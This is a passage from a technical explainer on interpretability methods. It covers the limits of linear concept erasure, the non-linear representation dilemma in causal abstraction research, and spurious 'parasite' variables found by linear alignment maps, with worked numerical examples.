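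The guarantee doesn't cover every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose the score is always 0 when the concept is present. When the concept is absent, the score is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 one third of the time. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.67, and a threshold of −0.5 classifies 83% of examples correctly if half of them contain the concept.

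LEACE's guarantee also does not cover subsets of the data. If ownership and turn are balanced, the average activations for black and white discs are the same over all Othello positions, so LEACE removes nothing. But a linear probe still predicts the colour perfectly among positions with black to move. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole data set from erasure within each class of the task.

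### Kernels and recovery by a non-linear probe

The Othello case also shows that linear erasure can miss information that is encoded non-linearly. LEACE leaves the activations as they were, so a non-linear probe still recovers a disc's colour from them. The network's predictions don't change either, but this doesn't mean that the network makes no use of the information that determines the colour.

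Kernel-based erasure extends the protection to curved functions of a chosen kind. It applies the zero-covariance condition, or the contest with a predictor, to features computed from the activations, such as all their squares and products. For Othello, this would cover the product of ownership and turn. But protection against one kernel may not hold against another. Suppose an activation is equally often +1 and −1 when the concept is present. When the concept is absent, the activation is 0 half the time, +√2 a quarter of the time and −√2 a quarter of the time. The average is 0 and the average square is 1 in both groups, so erasure based on squares has nothing to remove, but a probe can still detect the concept every time by checking whether the activation's absolute value is 1.

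An edit that erases a concept must also produce activations that the network can process. If the features are h₁, h₂ and h₁h₂, the product must be 1 whenever h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so an edit cannot set it to zero without changing h₁ or h₂. Other methods aim to make the activations statistically independent of the concept. No probe could then recover the concept, but independence is hard to verify in thousands of dimensions, because a probe that fails may only have been too weak or had too few examples.

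If a non-linear probe beats chance on new examples after linear erasure, some information about the concept remains in the activations. That information may be a by-product with no role in the network. For example, if an activation averages zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1 in one and 2 in the other, a probe that looks at its size is right 66% of the time. Such a difference could arise simply because one group of texts is more varied. To learn about use, the analyst also has to run the rest of the network on the erased activations:

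| Non-linear probe after linear erasure | Behaviour that depends on the concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | disappears | The later layers used the erased direction, or another feature that overlaps with it. |
| Fails | remains | The information reaches the output by another route, such as other tokens, or the probe was too weak. |
| Succeeds | disappears | The later layers relied on the linear part and can't make do with what is left. |
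| Succeeds | remains | The later layers may use what is left, or the information may reach them by another route. |

In the last case, the analyst has to change the remaining information and see whether the output changes with it. This requires a non-linear intervention, which has its own problems.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The most ambitious interventions, known as causal abstraction, test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the two objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One algorithm checks whether the objects in the left pair are equal, does the same for the right pair, and compares the two answers. If the network works this way, its activations should contain a value for "left pair equal". Copying that value from a run on one input into a run on another should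 then affect the output just as it would in the algorithm.

The value may be spread over many activations, so researchers look for an invertible function φ, the alignment map, that puts it into coordinates of its own:

1. Compute φ(h) for both inputs.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates in the first with those from the second.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and run the rest of the network.

They train φ to make the outputs agree with the algorithm, and report how often they agree on test examples. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit, and proved that some map then matches any network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

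- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild for large language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice, even for models with large vocabularies.

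The proof builds the map one layer at a time. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give every input its own number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the entire input, and therefore determines the value of each variable in the algorithm.

Suppose two inputs have the coordinates (1, 1) and (2, 2). Replacing the first input's first coordinate with the second input's gives (2, 1), a combination that no real input produces. No activations correspond to this combination yet, so the proof can assign them. The two numbers are enough to work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and the proof assigns to (2, 1) some unused activations that make the network give that answer. Uncountably many activations do this and only countably many combinations need them, so each combination can have its own. The map therefore computes the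 algorithm's answer and stores it in a lookup table, and the network only produces the output.

Sutter and colleagues tested trained maps on a small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, using the task with two pairs. Linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. This difference could be taken as evidence about where the network makes its comparisons, but it disappeared when the map was an invertible neural network. Such maps also reached over 80% agreement on a network with random weights.

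The next experiment used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% agreement on models with random weights. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to full agreement only once the model had finished training.

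The dilemma in the paper's title is therefore that linear maps can miss variables the network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps find any variable in any network. Researchers have no agreed way to choose a level of complexity in between. Interventions were supposed to solve this same problem in the older debate about probes.

### Held-out names and new kinds of input

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it describes an extreme form of overfitting. In one experiment, their maps failed to match an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first object. The same kind of map fitted 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small for the lookup table that the proof requires.

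The test sentences in the main language experiment were new, but the names in them also occurred in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The linear map also did fairly well on the trained model. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to use non-linear maps, because it distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that has not, but it covers only one task and one model.

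A philosophical reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), accepts the theorem and compares it to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The reply allows a loose definition but argues that not every computation a system carries out in this sense explains its behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the system does in new circumstances. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, the child should also manage with arrows pointing up or down, which a lookup table would not predict. The reply also argues that the right limits on the map may differ between kinds of system and task, so it doesn't treat linearity as a general rule.

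### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose h₁ is −1.5 for masculine subjects and 1.5 for feminine ones, and has no effect on the output. The network uses a plural verb when h₂ is positive, but h₂ is −1 for every sentence in the test because all the subjects are singular. If the map's new coordinates are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, a sentence with a masculine subject has coordinates (−2.5, −0.5) and one with a feminine subject has (0.5, 2.5). Copying the first coordinate from the feminine sentence into the masculine one gives (0.5, −0.5), which corresponds to h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5. Because h₂ is now positive, the verb becomes plural, which makes it look as if gender controlled number.

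They proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another switches the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers pure rotations. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map that made a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which changed the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates, and both worked on held-out examples. Testing on new examples of the same kind therefore doesn't catch this error, because the direction does separate the inputs.

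Two other checks did suggest that the model doesn't use the two coordinates. Removing them from Llama's activations lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as little as removing two random directions. This is strong but not conclusive evidence, because other parts of the model might have compensated. The researchers also moved activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the outputs. For real subject-verb agreement in number, the activations from unmodified sentences already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the two spurious variables, the inputs' activations differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other.

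### How far to restrict the map

The dilemma is the strongest argument for restricting concept functions. Someone who doubts a flexible probe can normally ask for an intervention, but the theorem shows that an equally flexible intervention proves nothing by itself. The argument is weaker for a concept function that only reads the activations, because testing it on new labelled inputs can reveal whether it is just a lookup table. It applies fully when the analyst also uses the function to change the concept and treats the result as evidence of what the network does.

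An analyst who allows only linear maps can also miss how a network stores information. In the smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences, swapping linear subspaces almost never worked, while an intervention designed for the onion code usually did. That intervention was non-linear, but its form followed from a specific hypothesis and left little room for a lookup table. Restricting non-linear maps in this way guards against the theorem's construction without assuming that every concept is encoded linearly.

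Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing between linear and non-linear maps case by case, using linear ones where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. A non-linear map is more convincing if it also works on names or objects absent from its training data and fails on a copy of the network with random weights. For large language models, using only linear maps may miss little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case of anyone finding a non-linear variable that affects a pretrained model's output. But the successful searches it lists were all limited to linear maps, so they could not have found such a variable.
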